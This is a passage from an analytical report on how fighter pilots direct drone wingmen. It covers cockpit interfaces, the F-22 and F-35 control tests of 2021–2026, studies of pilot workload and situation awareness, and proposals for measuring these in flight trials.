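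Hard turns make this worse. An 80-kilogram pilot's arm weighs about 4 kilograms, but at 7 g it feels like 28. Her head and helmet might feel like nearly 50, so bending forward to read a tablet could be painful or dangerous. Ordinary gloves also stop many touchscreens from sensing a finger. Conductive fingertips or another kind of screen can fix that, but the pilot still can't feel the edge of a button.

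Fitts's law gives a rough estimate of the time needed to touch a button, *T* = *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance the hand travels, *W* is the button's width, and *a* and *b* are constants measured for the device and its users. For a hand moving 30 centimetres to a 2-centimetre button, the logarithm is about 4.9. Halving the button's width raises it to 5.9, as much as doubling the distance would. Large buttons are therefore faster to touch, but they leave less room for the map and can force the pilot through more menus, and each extra touch adds a chance of error. If each touch has a 2% chance of going wrong, an order that needs five touches has nearly a 10% chance of containing a mistake.

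Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who has tried using a tablet in flight, found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while thinking about another aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, who then ran Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said in 2024 that touch-based interfaces might be the fastest way to begin experiments but not the final answer. Both men's doubts deserve some weight because their companies have spent years developing such interfaces.

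A built-in display sits higher than a separate tablet, so the pilot's eyes travel less between it and the outside world. It can also show the wingmen on the same map as everything else. With a tablet, the pilot may have to match tracks across two screens, and could send a wingman after the wrong track. However, changing a fighter's own displays takes longer, and the F-22's screens have push-buttons around the edges, which are easy to feel through gloves but awkward for drawing a patrol area.

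Switches on the stick and throttle let the pilot give orders mostly without looking down. Her hands are already there, even in a hard turn, and she can learn the switches by touch. They suit a small set of urgent orders such as "come back" or "break off". Two presses of a four-way switch could select any of 16 orders, but she would have to remember them all, and most switches in a fighter already have other functions. If a switch moves the radar in one mode and a wingman in another, she can give a wingman an order by accident.

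Voice commands leave the pilot's hands and eyes free and work with gloves on. They work well for things that have names and badly for things she would have to point to, such as "that block there". Cockpit noise makes speech harder to recognise, and so do the straining and short breathing that pilots use to stay conscious under high g. She may also be on the radio when she needs to speak to the wingman. To check that the software recognised a command correctly, she has to look at a display or wait for a spoken reply, which uses up some of the time saved by speaking.

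Gaze is a fast way to point. The pilot looks at a symbol, an eye tracker works out which one, and she presses a physical button to select it. Without the button, she would select symbols just by reading the screen. An eye-tracker error of one degree is about 1.2 centimetres on a display 70 centimetres away, so the system could easily select the wrong symbol when two are close together. The pilot still has to look at the display, unless the symbols are shown in her helmet.

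In *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, Dudek (2025) compared several of these methods in studies with German Air Force fighter pilots. The pilots could give orders using touchscreen buttons, touchscreen gestures, voice, or gaze combined with physical buttons. Two of the four main studies tested the whole system, one examined the ways of giving orders, and one examined software that checks the orders. Dudek found that how well each method worked depended strongly on the situation, and recommended offering pilots a choice of methods.

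That fits the physical differences between the methods. A pilot might draw a patrol area on a screen during a quiet transit and speak a short order in a turn. But an ordinary ground simulator can't reproduce sustained g, so the studies are better evidence about attention and menus than about how well a pilot can move an arm at 7 g. Offering a choice of methods also adds to training, since pilots have to know several of them well enough to use them under pressure.

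### Software that criticises the pilot's order

Dudek's system can also comment on an order while the pilot is giving it. If she tells a wingman with 10 minutes of spare fuel to patrol for 30 minutes, the software points out the problem and suggests an alternative, perhaps the other wingman. The thesis compares this critiquing approach with one in which the software proposes a solution and the pilot accepts or rejects it.

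Having the software critique the pilot's plan can help her notice the system's errors, but it takes longer than working from the software's proposals. Both effects probably arise because she has to form her own plan before seeing the software's. If the software then flags a problem based on a wrong fuel figure, she can compare the objection with her own plan. A pilot who starts from a proposal has thought less about the problem and may accept a plausible plan without noticing its flaws.

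Dudek recommends choosing between the two for each application. A few extra seconds seldom matter on a patrol, but an intercept may allow less time. The most urgent tasks can also be the ones where an unnoticed error does the most harm, so a designer can't simply use proposals for all of them.

### Flights from 2017 to the F-35 test

Tablets for directing combat drones date back to at least March 2017, when drone pilots tried a tablet interface for Kratos's UTAP-22 over two days at a base in California, according to Housman, in *DIUx team convenes at Hap Arnold Center*. The UTAP-22 later made Skyborg's first flight. Autonodyne, a Boston software company that now supplies the US Air Force's cockpit interface, took part in the trials.

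Seapower's *GA-ASI Demonstrated Airborne MUM-T Using MQ-20 Avenger* reported that on 25 August 2021 General Atomics flew an MQ-20 that took commands from a rugged tablet aboard a King Air 200, a twin-propeller aircraft standing in for a fighter. The tablet was connected to Autonodyne software. TWZ's *Here’s How Fighter Pilots Could Control “Loyal Wingmen” Via A Tablet* pictured pilots wearing such a tablet on the thigh. The King Air was reasonable for testing the connection, but it turns far more gently than a fighter.

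In 2024, Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flew several air-to-air tests in which a pilot in one aircraft used a touchscreen to command other aircraft flown by AI. Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* describes the commands as real-time. A photograph published by TWZ shows a touchscreen in the back seat of an L-39, a light training jet that Skunk Works had used to control drones. If the Iowa flights used that arrangement, the person giving commands could have left the flying to someone else, which an F-22 pilot, alone in the aircraft, cannot do.

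Fighter crews have also controlled the XQ-58A, the Kratos jet that the Marine Corps is developing. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, Air Force Research Laboratory, 2025) reported that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58As in air combat training at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilots probably shared the same two drones or took turns with them, because *Fighter pilots integrate drones into air combat training* (Air Force Times, 2025) counted two in the exercise, and Trimble's *Crewed Fighters Control Uncrewed XQ-58As In Latest USAF Demo* also described one pair. Trimble noted that the Air Force had released few details.

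Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who works on these tests at Eglin, later described a two-versus-two scenario beyond visual range. An F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58As, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026). This may have been the same event or a later one. McMullen's teams required the AI agents to request permission before simulated shots. The interface therefore has to show the pilot these requests as well as transmit her orders, and a request may arrive while she is busy with something else.

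The F-35 has had a more limited test. In spring 2026, a pilot in an F-35 parked at Edwards Air Force Base in California used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 during a 3.5-hour flight (Autonodyne, 2026). A satellite link carried the orders beyond the line of sight. According to The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026), the MQ-20 manoeuvred, changed waypoints and sent the F-35 tracks from ADS-B, a system aircraft use to broadcast their own positions. An enemy fighter would be unlikely to do so. The test showed that the F-35 and the drone could exchange messages for hours, but not whether a pilot could command the drone while flying.

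The main public tests appear below, including the three F-22 tests described in more detail later in this section. The sources for those three are General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025), Lockheed Martin (2025), Autonodyne's February 2026 statement, and D'Urso's report of the October 2026 flight. TWZ cautions that nobody outside the programme knows how much similar testing has been done in secret.

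| Date | Crewed aircraft | Wingman or stand-in | Interface | Orders sent | What was simulated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2021 | King Air 200 | MQ-20 | Rugged tablet | General command and control | The King Air stood in for a fighter | Seapower |
| 2024 | Aircraft used by the University of Iowa | AI-flown aircraft | Touchscreen | Real-time commands | Air-to-air missions | Lockheed Martin |
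| Announced July 2025 | F-16C and F-15E | XQ-58A, probably two in all | Unclear | Unclear | Air combat | Hodges |
| 21 October 2025 | F-22 | MQ-20 | Tablet, through GRACE | A specific mission profile | The combat mission | General Atomics; Lockheed Martin |
| Late 2025 | F-22 and F-16, in separate tests | MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | Wingman missions | Unclear | Autonodyne |
| 13 February 2026 | F-22 | MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | Manoeuvres, waypoints, patrol, engagement | The engagement | Autonodyne; General Atomics |
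| Spring 2026 | F-35, parked | MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | Manoeuvres, waypoints, sharing tracks | The F-35 stayed on the ground | Autonodyne; The Aviationist |
| By mid-2026 | F-15E and F-16 | Two XQ-58As | Unclear | Two-versus-two scenario | Missile shots | Aerospace America |
| Early October 2026 | F-22 | One YFQ-44A | Unclear | High-level tactical directives | Combat tasks | D'Urso |

### The F-22 and MQ-20, October 2025

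On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 in flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range. A General Atomics spokesman believed it was the first demonstration of its kind with an F-22, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

The pilot gave orders on a tablet that worked with the F-22's GRACE (Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment) module. According to The Aviationist, GRACE adds processing power and pilot interfaces to the F-22 and lets it run software that was not written for it. L3Harris, an American electronics company, supplied its Banshee data link and a Pantera radio for each aircraft. An order therefore seems to have passed from the tablet through GRACE to the F-22's radio, then across the data link to the MQ-20.

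General Atomics stressed that the government owned the communications technology and that engineers could move flight hardware from one aircraft to another. This is useful for an air force that wants many types of fighter to direct many types of wingman. Operational F-22s may use a different link, though. TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First Fighters To Control Fighter Drone* called the F-22's existing Inter-Flight Data Link, which is hard to intercept or jam, the likely choice. If so, the delays and range in the October test might not apply to operational F-22s.

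Lockheed Martin described the pilot's order as a command to execute "a specific mission profile". That could mean starting a plan the team had prepared before take-off, which takes much less of a pilot's attention than building one in flight. The company also called its interface simple and intuitive, but gave no measurements to support this.

The companies gave different accounts of who led the flight. General Atomics presented it as part of its own series of demonstrations, paid for from internal research funds. Lockheed Martin told Defense One that Skunk Works had "led and orchestrated" it. General Atomics was competing for the CCA production contract at the time and Lockheed Martin makes the F-22, so both stood to gain from the publicity.

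According to TWZ, Lockheed Martin also said that the pilot used the Skunk Works interface, so this was a different test from the late-2025 F-22 flight at Edwards that Autonodyne lists among its own. By the end of 2025, F-22 pilots had apparently used tablets with two companies' software to direct the same type of drone.

### The F-22 and MQ-20, February 2026

In the test that General Atomics announced on 23 February 2026, the F-22 pilot used Autonodyne's Bashi interface. Reports differed on whether it ran on a tablet. General Atomics and Defense One (2026) both named Bashi, but General Atomics did not mention a tablet, and Defense One mentioned one only for the previous year's test. A reader could easily conclude that the Air Force had moved the controls to the F-22's own displays.

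Bashi, the interface used in the February flight, ran on a tablet. Autonodyne, which makes Bashi, dated the flight to 13 February and said that the pilot gave the orders "using the Bashi tablet". Trimble's *Bashi Tablet Unveiled As Interface Between F-22s, CCAs* described it the same way. Bashi is software, and another version could run on a built-in screen.

Autonodyne lists the same pilot orders as General Atomics, except that it omits "airborne threat engagement tasks". General Atomics also refers to a "live engagement" between the MQ-20 and the F-22. This appears to mean that both aircraft were really flying and working together, because The Aviationist describes the threat engagement as simulated.

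The companies published less about the engagement order than about any other, though it matters most for the use of weapons. The pilot may have picked a target and told the MQ-20 to attack it, or may have approved a target that the software had already chosen. Those would be very different decisions, even if both took a single touch. It is also unclear whether the pilot had to give separate approval before a simulated shot, as the Eglin teams required.

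Autonodyne did this work under a sole-source Department of the Air Force contract to develop and integrate a pilot-vehicle interface. Bashi is therefore more likely than most company demonstrations to resemble what F-22 squadrons will use. According to Autonodyne, the flights with the F-22, F-16 and F-35 used a full operational configuration that included GRACE and the A-GRA standard. The company expected the Air Force to develop tactics and bring in the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A next.

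### The F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026

Crewed fighters began flying alongside the actual CCA prototypes in summer 2026 but did not control them. An F-35, for example, flew in formation with a YFQ-44A but sent it no orders (曾, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*). Anduril said in September that teaming work had already progressed through simulations with the real software and hardware.

In the early October test, the F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose autonomy software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso's report on the Air Force's announcement. Anduril confirmed that this was the first such test between an F-22 and a YFQ-44A. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) also described the test as tactical command and in-flight control.

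This was an advance on the MQ-20 tests because the wingman was a prototype of an aircraft the Air Force is buying. The organisations involved were also closer to the people who will use it. 曾 lists a test squadron from Nellis, the office responsible for the F-22, and the Experimental Operations Unit among them.

The pilot may well have used Bashi again, though this is an inference from the Air Force's funding of Bashi's development and the 309th Software Engineering Group's part in both this test and the one with the parked F-35. It is also unclear how broad the directives were, since "high-level" could describe either "patrol here" or "defend this area."

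### What the flight reports leave out

David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft company, praised the "flawless execution" of the February mission. As with the X-62A's 27 intercepts, a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. It would take about 300 consecutive orders without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% fail. The companies have not published the number of orders or the number of mistakes.

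The kind of mistake also matters. A pilot might select the wrong wingman, touch the wrong track, or believe that a wingman has accepted an order when it has only received it. Software could still carry out each of these orders perfectly, so a report that counted only the wingman's performance would record a success.

Task times are missing as well. A useful measurement would run from when the pilot decides to give an order until she knows the wingman has accepted it, with a separate figure for her time looking down. A tablet could record the touches and replies, and an eye tracker could record where she looked. Designers could then compare a tablet with voice or a built-in display for the same order. As far as public reports show, nobody has made that comparison in a fighter in flight.

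The F-22 tests also provide little evidence about managing several wingmen. The pilot in the October 2026 test controlled one YFQ-44A, and accounts of the MQ-20 demonstrations describe one drone at a time. Lockheed Martin says it has demonstrated a tablet that lets the pilot of an F-22 or F-35 direct several drones to engage enemies, but it does not describe that demonstration as a flight. A pilot with two wingmen has to give more orders and also remember which drone is doing what and which one has sent her a question. The XQ-58A flights provide better evidence because each pilot controlled two drones.

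The Eglin flights were also the ones in which testers most clearly set out to study the pilot. The main purpose of the two-versus-two test was to understand a pilot's workload and situation awareness when she manages autonomous aircraft as well as her own. McMullen said the team developed recommendations for the interface, including how best to show what the autonomy is doing and planning, according to Aerospace America. The recommendations suggest that the displays needed work, but without the workload scores it is impossible to tell how close the pilots came to being overloaded.

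## What directing wingmen does to a pilot's workload

Air forces expect wingmen to reduce the pilot's workload as well as bring her more missiles. If a wingman searches ahead with its own radar, for example, she doesn't have to point her aircraft there. TWZ's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying* (2022) described a plan to give each pilot up to five drones to carry weapons, jam, gather intelligence or serve as decoys. Delegating such tasks is meant to let pilots concentrate on higher-level decisions, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAWCAD Demonstrates F-35 Control of Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026).

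But the pilot also has to plan the wingmen's work, monitor it, and change the plan when one of them runs short of fuel or meets a new threat. The researchers who designed the eight-drone display described earlier see an advantage in giving dangerous tasks to uncrewed aircraft while people concentrate on complex ones, but they warn that controlling several aircraft at once could exceed a person's mental limits (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026, *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*).

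### Cropsey's warning and the proposed ratios

Cropsey's remark about "drowning people in the data" was part of a broader complaint, reported by Trevithick, that mental load was "literally overwhelming" operators' ability to do everything the service needs in real time. CCA would connect one person to many more sensors and leave that person responsible for lethal decisions. Cropsey's model for a solution was the mobile phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. A simple interface works well for giving orders, since a pilot doesn't need to know how a wingman calculates its route. But when she is judging a track, a simple symbol may hide a disagreement between sensors that should make her hesitate.

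The F-35's designers first aimed for "low workload" but settled for "manageable single seat" workload after concluding that the original goal was unrealistic among dense modern threats, according to SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot* (2012). Directing wingmen would add to that workload. Manufacturers are offering new equipment to help. For example, BAE Systems has unveiled a helmet display meant to let a fighter pilot act as a one-person command centre, according to Sampson's *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026). This is a design goal rather than a measured result.

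In 2023 General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted pilots to learn to work with one CCA before the Air Force asked them to control two or more (Tirpak 2023, *ACC Boss*). Other proposals range from three wingmen per fighter to eight. Lockheed Martin announced in October 2024 that it was investing in technology for its F-35 to control eight, according to EurAsian Times' *F-35 Lightning II*.

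In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said that one fighter could control more drones than the service had previously thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy. He based this on testing and simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. The number is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with any measure of the pilots' workload. In the public flight tests with fighters, pilots have controlled one or two drones.

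These ratios also depend on what "control" means. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, worked with experienced drone operators in a simulated ground control room. One operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft, mainly by checking that their systems were healthy, but could manage the missions and sensors of only three. With the original display, an operator took five minutes to check one of five aircraft. A clearer display cut this to two minutes, and it still took two minutes with ten aircraft. These operators were not also flying a fighter, so even three aircraft may be too many for a pilot with the same software.

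### How researchers measure workload and awareness

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask the pilot. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used questionnaire, people rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, along with their effort, frustration and performance. They usually answer afterwards, so a pilot who was overwhelmed for 20 seconds of a 15-minute mission might still give the mission a moderate score. The Instantaneous Self Assessment is a single rating on a five-point scale, quick enough to use during a mission, although answering it takes a little attention.

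Researchers can also give the pilot a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If she responds more slowly while directing three wingmen than while directing one, she probably has less spare capacity. This method can reveal a problem before her flying gets worse, but only if she treats the light as less important than the mission.

Physiological measures provide a more continuous record. As workload rises, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, and the pupils widen. Electrodes on the scalp can record changes in brain activity, and an eye tracker can show where a person looks and for how long. All of these signals also change for reasons other than workload. Bright sunlight narrows the pupils, for example, and a hard turn raises the heart rate.

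*Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021) tested how well physiological signals could reveal overload. Fourteen volunteers, with an average age of 24, flew a simulated search-and-rescue aircraft while working with three drones. Every 21 to 24 seconds, a drone prompted them to say whether a set of nine images contained a person. Each volunteer flew four eight-minute missions. Two were harder, with restricted zones closer to the route and more radio channels to remember. In the harder missions, their heart rates rose, their pupils widened and they flew less accurately.

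A program used the heart signals to tell the harder missions from the easier ones with about 75% accuracy when the researchers trained and tested it on data mixed from the whole session. When they trained it on the first two missions and tested it on the last two, its accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. The second test is closer to real use, because a cockpit system would have to judge a pilot's present state from earlier recordings. If a cockpit simplified its displays whenever such a program detected overload, it would often do so at the wrong time. The number of drones stayed at three throughout, so the experiment can't show how much workload each one adds.

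Researchers can measure a pilot's situation awareness by pausing a simulation, blanking the displays and asking her where everything is. They can also question her while the simulation is running and time her answers, which suits real flight better because it doesn't require a pause.

*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes an experiment by Hainley and colleagues in which pilots took over some of the flying from automation. Their workload rose and their awareness fell with each additional part of the flying they had to control by hand. During busy periods they also gave less attention to fuel, altitude and terrain. This supports having software steer the wingmen, but it doesn't show how much attention supervising them requires.

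### What drones cost a fighter pilot

*Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance* (McMullen and Grass, 2013) describes an early American experiment in which 34 military aviators flew close formation behind a computer-generated leader in F/A-18 simulators. Each aviator first flew for five minutes with no other task. They then flew the same route twice more in random order, once while using a targeting sensor, a job they knew well, and once while directing drones from a tablet. The drone task required at least 36 interactions with the tablet. The aviators sent drones to photograph four sites, searched the pictures for missile launchers, and sent other drones to attack them.

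The average distance from the leader was 51 metres with no extra task, 73 metres with the sensor and 86 metres with the drones. The distance also varied more, as its standard deviation rose from 23 metres to 30 and then 39, so the aviators were probably holding position less well, although a pilot might also drop back deliberately to have more time to react. About three-quarters of them finished the drone task. Those with more flying hours did not do significantly better.

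The aviators gave the sensor and drone tasks very similar workload ratings, even though they flew farther back when directing the drones, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference. Some of the difference might disappear with training, because the aviators had used targeting sensors for years but had only a short introduction to the drone tablet. Close formation is also an unusually severe test. McMullen and Grass acknowledged that it was unrealistic for this mission, but chose it because small lapses in attention would show up in the following distance.

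Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, studied something closer to the job of a pilot with CCA. They used recordings from an earlier experiment in which nine former military pilots each flew four simulated air battles. In each battle, the pilot had a fighter, three drones and ten minutes to destroy four enemy aircraft before a friendly bomber arrived. The researchers used the recordings to build a computer model of the pilot's tasks. They scored each task for how much seeing, hearing, thinking and hand movement it required, and added up the scores of tasks that happened at the same time.

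In the model, a pilot with three drones destroyed an average of 2.4 of the four enemies, compared with 0.2 for a pilot alone. Average workload rose from 34 to 42, well below the study's overload threshold of 60. The comparison favours the drones because the lone pilot faced four opponents without any support. A fairer test would replace the drones with human wingmen, to show how much of the gain came from having more aircraft and how much of the extra work came from directing the drones.

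The researchers also expected monitoring a drone and deciding whether to override it to take more work than giving it an order. They scored giving an order at about 7, whether it was a simple turn or a command to attack. They scored checking a drone's status at 9 and deciding whether to override it at 11.2. These scores are estimates rather than measurements of the pilots. If they are about right, a faster way to send orders would remove only a small part of the workload.

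*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports a more recent American experiment that used an F-16 simulator with four CCAs and a tablet. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each person flew four missions against enemy air defences. In two of the missions, they also had to avoid fishing boats that turned hostile.

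In one of the four missions, people who reported higher workload identified fewer targets correctly, with a correlation of −0.45. Scielzo and Lin found no significant link in the other three. If workload had no effect, four such tests would still produce at least one correlation this strong about one time in nine. Scielzo and Lin suspected that the boats had not made the missions hard enough. They also lost much of their physiological data, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked signals from the wristbands. Every mission included four CCAs, so the experiment couldn't show how much workload the CCAs added.

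### An attention budget

A simple calculation can show how the number of wingmen affects a pilot's workload. Suppose that flying and fighting take up 60% of her time, that she needs 8 seconds to give a wingman an order, and that the wingman then works for 60 seconds before it needs another. These numbers do not come from a test, although 8 seconds seems plausible for an order on a touchscreen.

Each wingman uses 8 of every 68 seconds, or about 12% of the pilot's time. With *n* wingmen, the share of her time in use is

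*U* = 0.60 + *n* × 8/68

One wingman brings the total to 72% of the pilot's time, and three bring it to 95%, including 35% for the wingmen. A fourth would take it to 107%, more than she could sustain. Eight would need 94% of her time for the wingmen alone. To fit eight into the 40% left over from flying her own aircraft, she would have to wait at least 152 seconds between orders to each one. That might be easy on patrol, but two fighters approaching head-on at the speeds used earlier would cover about 80 kilometres in that time.

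The result is also sensitive to the other inputs. If flying and fighting take 80% of the pilot's time, she can direct only one wingman. If she checks each wingman six times during its task, for one second each time, each one takes 21% of her time instead of 12%, and flying, fighting and directing three wingmen would take 122% of her time.

The average of 95% still makes the situation look better than it is, because orders don't arrive evenly spaced. In combat, the same event often affects all three wingmen. When a group of enemy aircraft appears, every wingman may need a new order while the pilot also has to manoeuvre. If the wingmen needed attention at random and independent times, two or more would need it at once only about 4% of the time.

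Giving three orders to wingmen takes a pilot 24 seconds if she does nothing else. If she can spare only 40% of her time, it takes a minute, during which the enemy comes about 32 kilometres closer. Her average workload over a 10-minute flight could be comfortable even if the flight included such a minute.

Andrews and colleagues' model shows the same problem. Workload with drones averaged 42 but reached 61 in a typical run when a radio message arrived while the pilot was dealing with an attack. In the typical run without drones, the peak was 47. Listening to a radio message scored only 6.6, but it was enough to push an already busy pilot over the limit. Radio traffic would probably be heavier in a real battle, and Andrews and colleagues expected pilots to need ways to reduce or pass on some of it.

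The budget also treats a pilot as able to attend to only one task at a time. This overstates her workload when she can combine tasks, such as listening to the radio while she turns. But the budget also leaves out the effort of switching between tasks, which understates her workload. Porat and colleagues describe how operators who switch between sources can lose their orientation and respond more slowly and less accurately. A pilot who looks up from a wingman's display has to work out again what the enemy is doing.

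### One order for the whole group

A pilot could spend less time directing wingmen by giving one order to all of them. If a single 8-second order kept three wingmen busy for the next minute, directing them would take 12% of the pilot's time, compared with 35% if each needed its own order.

*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) tested this with eight German Air Force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. In a fighter simulator in Munich, each participant directed three armed drones that had to find targets, attack them and check the damage. New missile sites appeared during the missions. In some missions they planned each drone's tasks by hand, while in others planning software fitted new tasks into the schedule and adjusted the rest.

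The software saved an average of only 0.9 seconds per order, but that average excludes all orders that took more than 20 seconds, most of which came from manual planning. Excluding them made the two groups easier to compare, but the slowest orders probably matter most in combat. Many of them occurred when a new task affected others already scheduled, and the software helped much more in those cases.

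The participants made three planning errors by hand and two with the software. Finding and correcting an error took them about 180 seconds on average by hand and about 20 seconds when the software pointed out the conflict, but five errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

Orders to the whole team saved more time. When a situation needed several drones, giving one team order was 9.5 seconds faster on average than giving each drone its own task, and the participants chose team orders in 81% of such situations. The software turned these orders into 105 individual tasks. The participants reassigned only nine of them, all of which the software had given to the participant's own aircraft.

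Heilemann and colleagues took these nine changes as evidence that pilots could spot and correct the software's poor choices. But a pilot is very likely to notice when software gives her an unwanted job, so the changes are weaker evidence that she would notice if it sent the wrong drone to a target.

The researchers then had each participant fly six full missions with different combinations of drones. Nobody reported feeling overwhelmed. The participants trusted the drones and kept their monitoring to a minimum, which worked well because the study included no drone or planning software failures. The researchers recommended adding failures in future studies.

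A team order can weaken a pilot's awareness in the same way as a ready-made proposal, because she does less of the planning herself. To send one wingman north and the other south, she has to consider their positions, fuel and weapons, and she will probably remember where she sent them. If she orders the pair to "defend this area", software assigns their positions, and she has to read the display to learn them. The software may also change the positions while she is looking elsewhere.

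In one design from earlier experiments in Munich, up to five drones negotiated among themselves how to divide a complex task. According to Heilemann and colleagues, this high level of autonomy made pilots complacent and reduced their situation awareness and control.

In a workshop held by Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, German Air Force pilots wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible to minimise workload, but within general limits the pilots set, such as keeping half of the drones within a certain distance. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reports that American pilots at first asked for as much information and detailed control as possible, but wanted less data as they gained confidence through repetition, especially in virtual environments. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall also considers simulations and exercises essential for building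 trust, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026).

A pilot who asks for less data may have learned what she can safely ignore, or she may have stopped checking. Researchers could tell which by introducing a fault without warning and timing how long she takes to notice it.

A flexible interface may offer a partial solution. Heilemann and colleagues let participants choose how much to leave to the software. For a task that needed only one drone, most participants chose both the drone and the task's place in its schedule, even though the software could have done this. They apparently had enough time to handle these details themselves. A busier pilot would be more likely to use team orders, so her awareness of each wingman might be weakest in the hardest part of the fight.

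### Keeping track of each wingman

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tried to measure pilots' situational awareness with an eye tracker. Five military helicopter pilots sat in an attack-helicopter simulator and used touchscreens to give tasks to drones, but didn't have to fly the helicopter. The number of drones gradually increased to seven.

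From time to time, a message on a side screen told the pilot to look at a particular drone on the map. The researchers measured how long the pilot's gaze took to travel from the message to the drone. A pilot who had lost track of the drone would take longer because they would have to search for it.

| Drones | Responses | Median time (seconds) | Mean time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
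|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots seemed to lose awareness of the drones' positions once they had more than two. The evidence for this is weak. The median response time rose with three drones but fell with four, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The pilots also gained practice during the experiment, so the effect of adding drones is hard to separate from that of learning. The researchers attributed a few very slow responses with two drones to insufficient training.

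The delays are too short to matter much in flight, but they are a sign that the pilot had to search. Eye movements showed that pilots sometimes looked first at the wrong drone, often apparently the one they had used most recently, before moving to the right one. In a cockpit, the same confusion could lead a pilot to give an order to the wrong wingman. A pilot also needs to know more than a wingman's position, since she could find the aircraft on the map at once and still have forgotten that it had no missiles left.

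### What simulators leave out and what a flight trial should measure

Ground simulators leave out sustained g-forces and the fear of being shot down. Some also make the pilot's own job much easier. In the Munich fighter simulator, software handled much of the work of operating the radar and other systems, and the participants used the autopilot more than 70% of the time. Heilemann and colleagues wrote that directing the drones would usually be about as complex as directing them from a ground control station. Their finding that nobody felt overwhelmed therefore may not apply to an F-22 pilot turning away from a missile.

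Simulator studies can also make wingmen seem harder to direct than they would be for a trained squadron. Many participants have only a short time to learn the interface, while operational pilots would practise for months.

A useful flight trial would have the same pilots fly similar missions with zero, one, two and four uncrewed wingmen, in random order. Some missions should use human wingmen instead, to separate the work of directing uncrewed aircraft from that of leading any larger formation. The missions should also include moments when several wingmen need orders at once and the radio is busy.

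The test team should first measure how well the pilot handles her own aircraft. They could record how quickly she responds to simulated missile warnings, how many radio calls she misses, and whether she lets her fuel fall below the planned level. To measure her awareness of the wingmen, a controller could ask her over the radio what a wingman is doing or how much fuel it has, and record how quickly and accurately she answers. These questions would add to her workload, so she should get the same number in every mission.

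Sensors could record the pilot's eye movements and heart rate during each engagement, and she could rate her workload afterward. The team would need to compare the heart data with the aircraft's g-forces so they don't mistake a hard turn for mental effort. They should also publish results for the worst 30 seconds of each mission alongside the average.

The trial should include faults that the pilot doesn't expect. A wingman could slowly leave its patrol area, for example, or follow the wrong one of two targets. As with the X-62A's intercepts, a short run without a miss would prove little. If pilots overlook one fault in ten, the team would need about 30 faults to be fairly sure of seeing a pilot overlook one.

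Flying enough missions to test every combination would be expensive, so most of the data will probably come from simulators. The US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment, a high-fidelity combat simulator, could provide much of it. Pilots there can complete more training sorties in a week than they usually fly in a year on live ranges, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle. Naval Aviation News (2026) reported that F-35 pilots have already used touchscreen tablets in the simulator to control several CCAs. If the same pilots repeated a few of those missions in the air, researchers could measure how much the simulator underestimates their reaction times and missed faults.

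## Who should hold control: pilot, second crew member or airborne battle manager

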